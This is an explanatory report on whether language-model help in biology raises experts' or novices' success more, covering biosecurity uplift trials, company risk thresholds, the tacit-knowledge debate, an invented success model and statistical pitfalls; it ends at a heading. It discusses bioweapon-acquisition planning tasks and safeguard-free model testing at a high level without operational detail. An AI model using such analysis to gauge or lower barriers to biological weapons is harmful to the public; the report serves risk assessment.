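# Does AI assistance in biology help skilled scientists more than novices?

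## The two claims and the people they are about

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that learn from enormous collections of text and can then answer questions and write in ordinary language. Biologists use them to digest papers, plan experiments and work out why an experiment failed. People with no training in biology can ask the same models the same questions. Since about 2023, researchers in biosecurity, the field that tries to keep dangerous organisms from spreading accidentally or deliberately, have argued about which group gains more.

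Two claims dominate the argument. The democratization claim is that AI gives untrained people abilities that only specialists used to have. The skill complementarity claim is that AI helps skilled users more, because it takes training to ask a model good questions, catch its mistakes and carry out its advice. Either claim would matter to people who run laboratories or teach in them, but most of the evidence comes from people who worry about biological weapons. It matters a great deal to them whether a new tool mostly helps a small number of specialists or the very large number of people who aren't specialists.

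Some prominent people hold both claims. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and added that people who already have expertise might do even more damage than before. The two claims are compatible because democratization is about whether novices can now do a task, while complementarity is about whose gain is bigger. A model might help a novice just enough to make a task possible and still add more to the work of an expert.

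### What a biologist gets from a language model

Much of laboratory science is reading. The relevant results are scattered across many papers, and a protocol (the written recipe for an experiment) often omits details that its authors took for granted. A model can gather these results and explain them at the reader's level. It can also write out a protocol step by step and help with troubleshooting, which means suggesting causes for a failed experiment based on a description of the result.

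In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) points to another advantage over a search engine: a model can mention a variable the user did not know to ask about. If that is right, it should matter most to beginners, who don't know what they are missing. Transformer describes almost the opposite benefit, troubleshooting "for people who know what to ask for", and much of the later disagreement is over this difference.

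Biologists also use AI systems called biological design tools, which learn from biological data and predict or design things such as proteins. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In Sandbrink's scheme, these tools raise the ceiling of what sophisticated groups can do, while language models spread existing abilities to more people. Outsiders find the tools hard to use. The Transformer article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. Claude could have explained the terms, but the writer thought that using the information would still have taken an exhausting amount of effort. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run such tools for their users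 within a few years and explain the output in plain language.

### How researchers measure the help

Uplift is the usual word for how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses the word this way, comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. By this measure, a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who can find the textbook, and early sceptics thought that this was all the models did. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, disagrees. He told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting a finished synthesis and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

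There is no agreed set of tools to compare an AI model with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses 2023 as its reference year. Participants in a trial run today use the current internet, where search engines put AI-written summaries above the results. Unless the organisers block those summaries, the group meant to work without AI still has some access to it.

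Those people are the control group, the participants who work without the model under test. A small experiment shows why a trial needs one. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports, and the company saw no sign of uplift. Had all eight used Claude, their success would have looked like Claude's doing. (Eight people are also far too few to rule uplift out.)

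That pilot was a laboratory trial in which participants did the physical work and researchers judged the results. Far more of the evidence comes from written tasks, which people do at a computer. Anthropic describes one in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had the internet, the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. But written tasks involve no laboratory work, so the scores don't measure tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge a model can supply.

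Elicitation means getting a model to give the best answer it is capable of. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model designed to reason at length before answering, describes using special training, software tools and careful prompts to do this, but still presents the results as a lower bound on the model's ability. Elicitation is especially important when comparing users, because a biologist may get more out of the same model than a beginner does.

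An expert baseline is the score of experts who took the same test as the model, usually with the internet and without AI. For a test of spotting and fixing errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and o1 scored lower. A baseline like this shows how the model compares with experts, but not how much a person gains by using it. To learn whether experts gain more than novices, a researcher has to measure each group's gain and subtract one from the other. Statisticians call that difference an interaction effect.

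### Novices, experts and the people in between

In this report, a novice is a person with little or no laboratory training in biology. A mid-level actor has some biological training, perhaps a degree or some time in a laboratory, but no specialist experience of the task. An expert has doctoral training or long practice, though not necessarily in the field the task requires. A plant geneticist, for example, is an expert in biology broadly but may be close to a beginner in virology.

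Researchers and companies draw the boundaries differently. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice and colleagues, 2023) describes an early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which the novices were students from outside the sciences. OpenAI's rules define a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which includes a biology graduate. Fortune (2025), explaining the company's worry about "novice uplift", wrote of people with limited scientific knowledge, and readers would probably picture someone with somewhat less training than OpenAI's definition requires. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as its example of a basic technical background. That example covers both an engineer who has never grown a cell culture and a microbiology graduate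 who has spent a summer in a laboratory, though in this report the engineer counts as a novice and the microbiologist as a mid-level actor.

People with doctorates are even harder to classify. In OpenAI's protocol test, the 19 scientists were the experts whose score the model had to match. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for help with novel weapons, biology PhDs received the help, and the standard was the work of a top-tier research team. People like the two SecureBio virologists who tested an OpenAI product for the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) are at the most skilled end of the range. One had six years of hands-on work on dangerous viruses and the other had ten.

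Sandbrink discusses a historical case that can't be classed simply as expert or novice. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, yet one hypothesis is that the cult failed partly because he missed an elementary point outside his own field. ChatGPT readily explained that point when Sandbrink tried it in June 2023. If a chatbot had explained it to the scientist, one camp could say that AI had helped an expert, and the other that AI had supplied expertise to a man who lacked it. Both camps can also claim any study that reports a gain for "trained biologists" without saying what the training was in.

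### The democratization claim

The usual starting point is an exercise at MIT, in which the teachers of a course called "Safeguarding the Future" asked their non-scientist students to find out whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had given the students an outline of how someone might try, including ways to get around a lack of laboratory skill. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

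That is a strong conclusion to draw from an hour of using chatbots. Sandbrink noted that no second group of students looked for the same information on the internet, so the exercise can't show uplift in the sense defined above. No one attempted the laboratory work either. The students did show that the chatbots of 2023 would give a coherent outline to people who could not have written one from memory, but an outline doesn't give those people the ability to carry it out.

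Sandbrink's own version of the claim is more guarded. He expected language models to lower the barriers to misuse, especially once they could act as laboratory assistants that guide less experienced people through an experiment with text, images and video. He thought models might later direct laboratory robots, which would make the user's manual skill less important. He left open whether the models available at the time taught sensitive topics better than a search engine, and he called the risks largely speculative. He also thought models could lead to harm even if they weren't very capable, because if people believe a laboratory task has become easier, more of them will try it, and one of them may succeed.

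### The complementarity claim

OpenAI took the opposing view in its *o1 System Card* of December 2024. It said its tests showed that o1 could help experts with the operational planning of recreating an existing biological threat. It also said its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI rated the risk as medium and considered the help to experts a limited danger because they already know a great deal.

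The first half of this statement is supported by a test in which six biology experts spent a week answering long questions about biological risk with access to o1. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet and said it sped up their searching, and two said it gave them information they would not otherwise have found online. OpenAI reports no matching test with non-experts. The second half is an inference that untrained people still can't do the work because it requires hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply.

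The inference is reasonable, but other results in the same document make it less certain. When 46 biologists compared o1's answers with good answers from human experts, they preferred o1's for accuracy 75% of the time and for ease of carrying out in a laboratory 80% of the time. o1 also beat the median expert on a multiple-choice test of know-how that people normally pick up by doing the work, but it did not beat the median expert at repairing faulty protocols. So by late 2024 a novice could get written advice that specialists often rated above advice from other experts. OpenAI relied on argument to answer the open question of whether the novice could act on it.

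OpenAI's statement is also narrower than full complementarity. It means only that people below a certain level of practical skill can't finish the work even with the model's help. Above that level, the gain might keep growing with skill, or it might shrink, since a leading specialist already knows much of what the model can offer.

Within months the company had stopped relying on that floor. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Fortune he expected some successors of o3, a later reasoning model, to reach the "High" risk level. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and for the first time treated a launch as High in biology. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but it took the precaution because it reasoned that a series of small improvements could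 add up to reaching the threshold. Anthropic took the same kind of precaution when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds.

OpenAI's outside testers, however, did not accept the democratization claim. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that would not refuse their requests. They expected it to help graduate students most, along with researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgment. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills, and that the system's errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months. They allowed for one exception, the inventive novice who is willing to persist, and called that the real threat. These are opinions formed by using the system,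 and nobody measured a graduate student's gain against an undergraduate's. Still, they raise the possibility, which neither claim covers, that people with intermediate skill benefit most.

### How the companies wrote the distinction into their rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Each company has one threshold for people with modest training and another for highly trained people. The table gives OpenAI's wording from April 2025 and Anthropic's from April 2026.

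| Threshold | User | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Individuals or groups "with basic technical backgrounds", for example undergraduate STEM degrees | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| High (OpenAI) | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
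| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significantly help them make or obtain, and deploy, novel weapons with potential damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" |
| Critical (OpenAI) | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole making of a threat "without human intervention" |

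OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean assistance beyond what the person could have managed anyway. High is close to a test of the democratization claim, but the person in the rule has some relevant background, while the students in the MIT exercise had none. CB-2 and the first half of Critical concern whether trained people become able to do something far worse than before, not whether they gain more than untrained people.

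This difference mattered when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company wrote that the model might save even experts substantial time, and that its testing supported a view of the model as a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities", which means that it complements the skills users already have. Read literally, CB-2 would cover Mythos Preview and many other models, because they all make expert teams more productive. Anthropic said it had meant a step change, like the one constant access to a world-leading expert would bring, and judged that the model fell short of that. The company found it hard to be confident either way about CB-1, but applied the safeguards regardless.

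Anthropic then revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The revision appeared in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on May 26, 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the test is now whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it moves attention from the team that receives the help to the specialist whom the model would replace. The second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold goes further in that direction, because the owner's skill hardly matters if a model and its equipment can do all the work.

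## How a user's skill can raise or lower the gain

An experiment done with a language model's help has roughly four stages. The user asks a question, judges the answer, does the lab work and, if the result is bad, works out what went wrong. The user's training could make the model more useful at every stage. But the model could also supply some of what people used to get from training, in which case beginners have more to gain because they have less training.

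### Asking the right question

Trained people know which details change the answer. A biologist whose experiment has failed will tell the model what equipment she used and which comparisons she ran, while a beginner may write only that it didn't work.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Students did six science exercises in 90 minutes with a chatbot, and each exercise came with a suggested prompt to type. The researchers deliberately left half of the prompts underspecified. Those prompts drew poor answers from every model the students might have used, while the well-specified prompts drew good ones. Buntz (2026), in *Why experts don't trust AI, even as nearly everyone uses it*, cites a similar pattern in Anthropic's Economic Index, where the correlation between the sophistication of prompts and the quality of answers was above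 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. People who write sophisticated prompts probably also ask different questions, so the wording may not explain all of the correlation.

A model can make up for some poor prompts by requesting missing details or guessing what the user meant. Newer models seem to be better at this. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, analysed novices' chatbot conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models coped much worse with low-quality prompts than 2026 models do. If that continues, prompting skill will matter less each year. It will still matter somewhat, because people have to think of using the model for more than a quick lookup, and Transformer observes that most users just ask what they would have typed into Google three years ago.

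### Judging the answer

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people without knowledge of the field can't judge whether an AI's answer is correct, so they have no way to spot any critical errors in the protocols it writes. Joe Torres, who helped to run the 2025 trial, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

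Checking information takes time even for experts. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a spy passed details of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists hoped this would save them work, but they couldn't rely on the information without checking it, so they ended up redoing the calculations and the laboratory work. Libya later acquired bomb designs too, but had nobody who could turn them into a bomb. The Soviets' expertise made the information usable, though the information saved them much less time than they had hoped.

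If a model is almost always right, skill at catching its errors adds little, and a user who defers to it does nearly as well as one who checks everything. A user can even do worse than the model would alone. Hindustan Times reports that novices using models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 hard troubleshooting questions written by SecureBio, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Some of that gap may be because the novices used older models. The rest would come from novices asking badly or not acting on good answers.

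### Doing the bench work

Most people expect skill to matter most in hands-on laboratory work. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that people learn laboratory skill from hands-on mentors and could not get it by reading the whole internet. As an example of tacit knowledge, Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that biologists sometimes say their cells look happy but can't really explain it.

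So far, companies report very little help from AI in the wet lab, where people handle living material and liquids. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* covers a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group. Of these leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, 21% in research analysis and 1% in the wet lab. But most people who work in company laboratories are already skilled at bench work. The survey is therefore evidence that AI adds little to existing bench skill, and almost no evidence about whether it could help someone acquire that skill.

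One way AI could replace bench skill is to capture it and teach it. The New York Times (2026) describes attempts to do this, from a journal founded in 2006 that publishes videos of experiments to Transfyr, a company that records video, sound and equipment data as scientists work. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could ever tell healthy cells from unhealthy ones without some human involvement. That claim seems too strong for so little evidence, and models can reason about some of what happens in a laboratory. On *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, the Claude Opus and GPT models did well on staining and imaging tasks compared with open-source models.

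The other way is to hand the bench work to robots, which Sandbrink thought models might one day direct. R&D World reports that Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, opened a service in March 2026 that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get an immediate price for running it on the company's machines. Customers of such a service still need the company to agree to the work.

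### Diagnosing failure

Experiments often fail, so a large part of laboratory skill is knowing what to try next. According to Hindustan Times, textbooks alone can't teach the essential skill of recognising what went wrong in one experiment and fixing it in the next.

Models now do very well on written questions of this kind. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. However, *BenchBench-Protocol*'s analysis of failures found that models were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but comparatively poor when they needed tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely explanation or the best approach. This may be why they did worse at troubleshooting and at adapting protocols.

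Whoever writes a test question about a failed experiment has already picked out the relevant facts, but in a laboratory the user has to pick them out, and a beginner may not notice the one that matters. An expert is therefore likely to get a better diagnosis from the same model. Cameras and direct access to equipment data would narrow the gap between experts and beginners, because the model would no longer depend on the user's description.

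### A worked example

How these effects combine is hard to see without numbers. The ones below are invented, and no study measured them.

Suppose that a model's advice is right with probability *q*. When it is wrong, the user notices with probability *d* and, having noticed, repairs the plan with probability *r*. The user ends up with a right plan either because the advice was right from the start or because it was wrong and the user caught and repaired it:

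chance of a right plan = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *r*

To finish the task, the user must also carry out the plan. Call the chance of doing that *h*, for hands, and multiply:

chance of success = *h* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *r*]

Suppose the AI's advice is right 60% of the time and both users repair 75% of the errors they notice. The novice notices 10% of errors (*d* = 0.1) and can carry out a right plan 20% of the time (*h* = 0.2). The expert notices 80% of errors (*d* = 0.8) and can carry out a right plan 90% of the time (*h* = 0.9). Suppose also that without AI, the novice would get the plan right 20% of the time and the expert 70%.

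With AI, the novice's chance of a right plan is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.75, or 63%, and the expert's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 84%. That is a gain of 43 percentage points for the novice and 14 for the expert. Someone who tested the two on paper would conclude that AI helps novices far more.

But then they go to the bench. The novice's chance of finishing rises from 4% to 12.6%, a gain of 8.6 points, and the expert's rises from 63% to 75.6%, a gain of 12.6 points. The novice's large improvement in planning mostly goes to waste, because four out of five right plans fail in the novice's hands. (Counted as a ratio, the novice still comes out ahead, since 12.6% is more than three times 4%.)

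The table shows the results when the advice becomes right 95% of the time, and when the model also coaches the novice at the bench, raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Invented case | Right plan, novice | Right plan, expert | Success, novice | Success, expert | Novice's gain | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 70% | 4% | 63% | | |
| Advice right 60% of the time | 63% | 84% | 12.6% | 75.6% | 8.6 points | 12.6 points |
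| Advice right 95% of the time | 95.4% | 98% | 19.1% | 88.2% | 15.1 points | 25.2 points |
| Right 60%, with coaching | 63% | 84% | 31.5% | 75.6% | 27.5 points | 12.6 points |
| Right 95%, with coaching | 95.4% | 98% | 47.7% | 88.2% | 43.7 points | 25.2 points |

More reliable advice almost closes the gap in planning, because it leaves very few errors for the expert to catch. The gap in success remains, and the expert's lead in points gained grows, because the expert can carry out nearly all of the extra correct plans. A little coaching reverses this result. With advice that is right 60% of the time, the novice gains more than the expert once coaching raises the novice's *h* from 0.2 to about 0.27. With advice that is right 95% of the time, *h* must reach about 0.31.

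Much of the dispute therefore depends on how reliable the models' advice is and whether they can teach bench work. In this example, the second determines who gains more.

The example favors the expert by assuming that they never reject correct advice, which real experts sometimes do. Suppose the expert rejects one right answer in ten and instead uses their own plan, which is right 70% of the time. With the more reliable model, the expert then has a right plan 95.2% of the time, slightly less often than the novice who believes nearly everything. The example also gives both users the same *q*, but a novice who asks worse questions would get worse advice and should have a lower *q*.

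### When the work has many steps

A single number for bench work doesn't show that a project usually has several steps, each of which can fail. This is Olvera's main argument against worrying too much about novices in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If seven steps each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is less than 1%. Olvera argues that AI helps substantially with research and planning, but the rest is physical work, so an unskilled person's overall odds stay extremely low.

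Multiplying the chances of success at each step is a reasonable way to think about this. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the 2025 trial, applies the same reasoning to the trial's three core tasks. So few participants completed all three that one or two lucky people could have changed the result of the comparison between the groups. Olvera is right that help with one step does little. If each of the seven steps has a 50% chance of success, raising one of them to 95% increases the chance of finishing from 0.8% to 1.5%. But help that raises every step to 80% would give a novice a 21% chance of finishing.

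The calculation also assumes that everyone gets only one try at each step. A person who gets two independent tries at a 50% step will pass it 75% of the time, and seven such steps give a 13% chance of finishing. A second try helps that much only if the person notices that the first one failed and does something different. Novices who don't know what went wrong may well repeat the mistake, and a model that could tell them would help more by doing so than by assisting with any single step.

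### The argument from tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley has made the fullest case that *h* will stay low whatever the models can do, drawing on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. A protocol, she argues, contains only what its writers could put into words. The rest of the knowledge an experiment requires is tacit, and some of it is unconscious, so people don't know they are doing the thing that makes the experiment work. Scientists pass it on by working side by side for a long time. Teams also have communal knowledge, which no single member has in full. An AI model's instructions are another written document, so even if they contain no errors, they don't give the reader laboratory skills or the ability to adapt a procedure to local conditions.

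Her main evidence comes from Soviet weapons that were designed at one institute and sent to other facilities for production. In the case she describes most fully, staff at the receiving plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, had samples and 400 pages of documents but failed after two years of trying. Scientists from the facility that had designed the weapon then came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site still took three more years. At another Soviet institute, leading virologists needed about five years of training to become competent at weapons work.

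These cases are good evidence that documents alone are not enough, even for professionals. They are weaker evidence about AI models because a model, unlike a document, can reply when a scientist describes a failed experiment. That ability is the reason people think models might help. The visiting scientists may have helped partly by answering questions. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists who work side by side can put one form of tacit knowledge into words, but says that there are other forms. The Soviet plants were also trying to produce weapons for a state, a much harder task than many that people worry about today.

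Some evidence suggests that models can put this kind of knowledge into words themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) makes that claim in its title, and tests whether such explanations help beginners by giving novice tutors different written versions of what experienced tutors know before the novices reply to students' mistakes. But these tutors work entirely in words, so an experiment with pipettes, the hand-held tools biologists use to measure out liquids, would be a much better test of Ouagrham-Gormley's claim.

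Her argument also differs from the complementarity claim, though the two are easy to confuse. She thinks experts are better placed to interpret a model's output, but adds that they would still have to validate it in the laboratory. And if top virologists needed five years to learn weapons work, a doctorate in virology doesn't make someone an expert in that work. Her argument implies a small gain for novices, and perhaps not a very large one for most biologists.

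### SecureBio's reply

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published by SecureBio on October 28, 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they estimate that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. They estimate that learning to run a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes months to years by their estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

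They agree that the harder skills are real barriers, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so the barrier Ouagrham-Gormley describes may not prevent misuse. In a passage Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, they add that competence doesn't mean perfection, and that imperfect technique can still give usable results. They don't claim that learning basic skills immediately equips anyone to develop a weapon.

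Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn the basics, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems, each year. These figures show that the skills are common, but not that people can learn them alone, because these students usually have teachers, teammates and a working laboratory. A covert beginner would have to learn without supervision, and the estimate of how long that takes comes from people who already have the skills. Experts are not always good at such estimates. In the podcast interview, Ouagrham-Gormley recalls former weapons scientists who first told her that the work was easy, then changed their minds when she asked them to go through it stage by stage.

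The two sides are also partly discussing different tasks. Jia and colleagues write about laboratory procedures for producing a pathogen. Ouagrham-Gormley means the whole weapons programme, and complains that other assessments stop after the first stage. Both could be right about their own task. They do conflict over adaptation to local conditions. She says every new site requires it, and SecureBio's own list puts it at months to years. If even the simplest route needs a lot of adaptation, foundational skills are not enough. Outsiders can't easily check this, since nobody should publish the details that would settle it.

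SecureBio left the effect of AI for a later post, but its argument bears on who gains more. Suppose the novice in the invented example can learn the basics without AI, so that *h* is 0.5 from the start. The novice's chance of success without a model is then 10%. Advice that is right 60% of the time raises it to 31.5%, a gain of 21.5 points, compared with 12.6 for the expert. The gain comes entirely from a better plan, which the novice is now skilled enough at the bench to use. So if SecureBio is right about basic skills, even a model that helps only with planning could help novices more than experts.

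The 2025 trial offers a rough check on novices' bench skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that both wrong advice and poor technique had held participants back. Of the 29 novices with AI who had a workable plan for one of the tasks, 12 completed it. That is 41%, much nearer to 0.5 than to 0.2, but it covers only one task, and the novices who reached a workable plan may have been more capable than the rest. All 29 could also ask a model for help at the bench, so it's unclear how much they learned from practice and how much from the model.

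## Choosing a measure of who gains more

In the first case of the invented example, the novice's chance of finishing rose from 4% to 12.6% and the expert's rose from 63% to 75.6%. The expert gained more in percentage points, but the novice gained more as a ratio, so two people could accept these numbers and still disagree about who gained more.

### Four scores for one result

The table scores the same result in four ways. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the novice's odds rise from 4:96 to 12.6:87.4.

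| Measure | Novice | Expert | Larger gain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 8.6 | 12.6 | Expert | Of every 100 people who try, how many more succeed? |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.15 | 1.2 | Novice | How many times as common is success as before? |
| Odds ratio | about 3.5 | about 1.8 | Novice | How many times as many successes are there for each failure? |
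| Share of failures removed | about 9% | about 34% | Expert | Of the people who would have failed, how many now succeed? |

A gain in percentage points is the easiest measure to use. Multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes, which is usually what someone estimating harm or benefit wants. A ratio of success rates suits someone who knows how often something happens now and wants to estimate how often it will happen with AI. But a ratio can make a tiny change look large. For example, a rise from one success in 10,000 tries to three triples the rate.

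Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the usual statistical method for yes-or-no results, produces them. The 2026 study of novices on computer-based biology tasks reports one. Readers easily mistake odds ratios for ratios of success rates, and the error is largest when success is common. In this example, the expert's odds of success nearly double, but the expert succeeds only 1.2 times as often.

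As Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps*, the ratio of rates also depends on whether we count successes or failures. The novice gains more if we count successes, but the expert gains more if we count failures, because the novice's failure rate falls to 91% of what it was and the expert's falls to 66%. The Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps addressed this problem in a 1958 paper that asked whether doctors should count the living or the dead. She recommended that when a treatment makes an event more common, researchers should compare the people who don't have the event. AI is supposed to make success more common, so her rule means comparing failures, as the last row of the table does.

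*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) shows when Sheps's measure will be the same in groups with different starting rates. Roughly, the treatment has to work for the same share of people in each group, whatever their chances without it, and must never turn a success into a failure. This makes the measure useful for finding the step at which a treatment starts to help one group more than another. In the invented example, the model removes 54% of the novice's planning failures and 47% of the expert's, nearly the same share. For the finished task, it removes 9% of the novice's failures and 34% of the expert's, so the difference arises during the bench work.

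The choice of measure matters even more when someone uses a trial of one group to predict the other group's gain. Suppose a trial tested only experts, and we know that novices succeed 4% of the time without AI. If novices gain as many percentage points as experts did, 16.6% of them will succeed with AI. Assuming the same ratio of success rates instead predicts 4.8%, assuming the same odds ratio predicts 7%, and assuming that AI removes the same share of failures predicts 37%. Predicting experts' results from novices' is worse, because applying the novices' ratio of success rates to experts gives a success rate of 198%.

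### Time saved and standards reached

None of these measures captures help given to someone who would have succeeded anyway. An expert who always finishes can't succeed more often, but might finish in half the time and so attempt twice as many projects. Measuring time saved shows how much more work a person can do. But time saved is hard to compare across skill groups, because researchers can record finishing times only for people who finish. If a model enables weaker novices to finish, but slowly, the average finishing time for novices may rise even though the model sped up everyone who used it.

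Another approach is to set a fixed standard and see who crosses it. In the example, only the novice crosses a 10% success rate, and only the expert crosses 70%. OpenAI's High threshold and the democratization claim both concern a standard of this kind. But this measure ignores the size of the gain, so at the 10% standard, a group that moves from 9.9% to 10.1% counts the same as the novice.

Percentage points are probably the best default for an argument about risk. But a trial is most useful when it publishes all four success rates, for novices and skilled scientists with and without AI, because readers can then calculate any measure above except time.

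### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that a group scores near zero with or without help. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that a group scores near full marks without help. In both cases the group shows little gain, even if the model would have helped it more on a better test.

The planning stage of the invented example has a ceiling problem. The expert got the plan right 70% of the time without AI, so they could have gained at most 30 percentage points. The novice gained 43 points, which is more than the expert could have gained even with a perfect model.

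The floor is a bigger problem in laboratory trials, where a participant may have to complete several steps to count as a success. If 20 novices worked without the model and 20 with it, at the success rates in the example, we would expect about one success in the first group and two or three in the second. There would be a 44% chance that nobody in the first group succeeded. We would learn very little about the novices' gain from a trial of that size, even though their success rate had tripled.

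For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Several suggested scoring the parts of a complex task separately, so that a participant who gets halfway still provides some information. But progress on early steps doesn't necessarily lead to more finished work. Researchers could also give experts a harder test than novices, but then the two gains would come from different tests. A single set of tasks that runs from easy to very hard seems better, if researchers try it on both groups first.

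### Why two separate tests are not enough

Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The usual cut-off is 5%, so an estimate has to be about twice its standard error, the typical size of its random error.

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each of four groups (novices and experts, with and without AI) and gets the success rates in the example. The novices' gain of 8.6 points has a standard error of about 3.9, so it is statistically significant. The experts' gain of 12.6 points has a standard error of about 6.5 and falls just short of significance. Someone who tested novices and experts separately might report that AI helps novices but not experts, even though the experts gained more points. The experts' gain is less certain only because success rates near 50% vary more by chance than rates near zero.

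The right procedure is to test the difference between the two gains. Here the difference is 4 points with a standard error of 7.5, which is compatible with no difference or with a larger gain for novices. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example with rounder numbers in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, where two experiments find effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference of 15 between them has a standard error of about 14, so it isn't significant.

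Testing each group separately can often suggest a difference between them that doesn't exist. If AI helps both groups equally, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the gain, exactly one of the two tests will come out significant half the time. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, by Bland and Altman, likewise found that separate tests of two groups can produce false positives up to 50% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Biologists often make this mistake. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers studying sex differences in a treatment's effect compared the effects in males and females directly only 29% of the time.

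### How many people the right test needs

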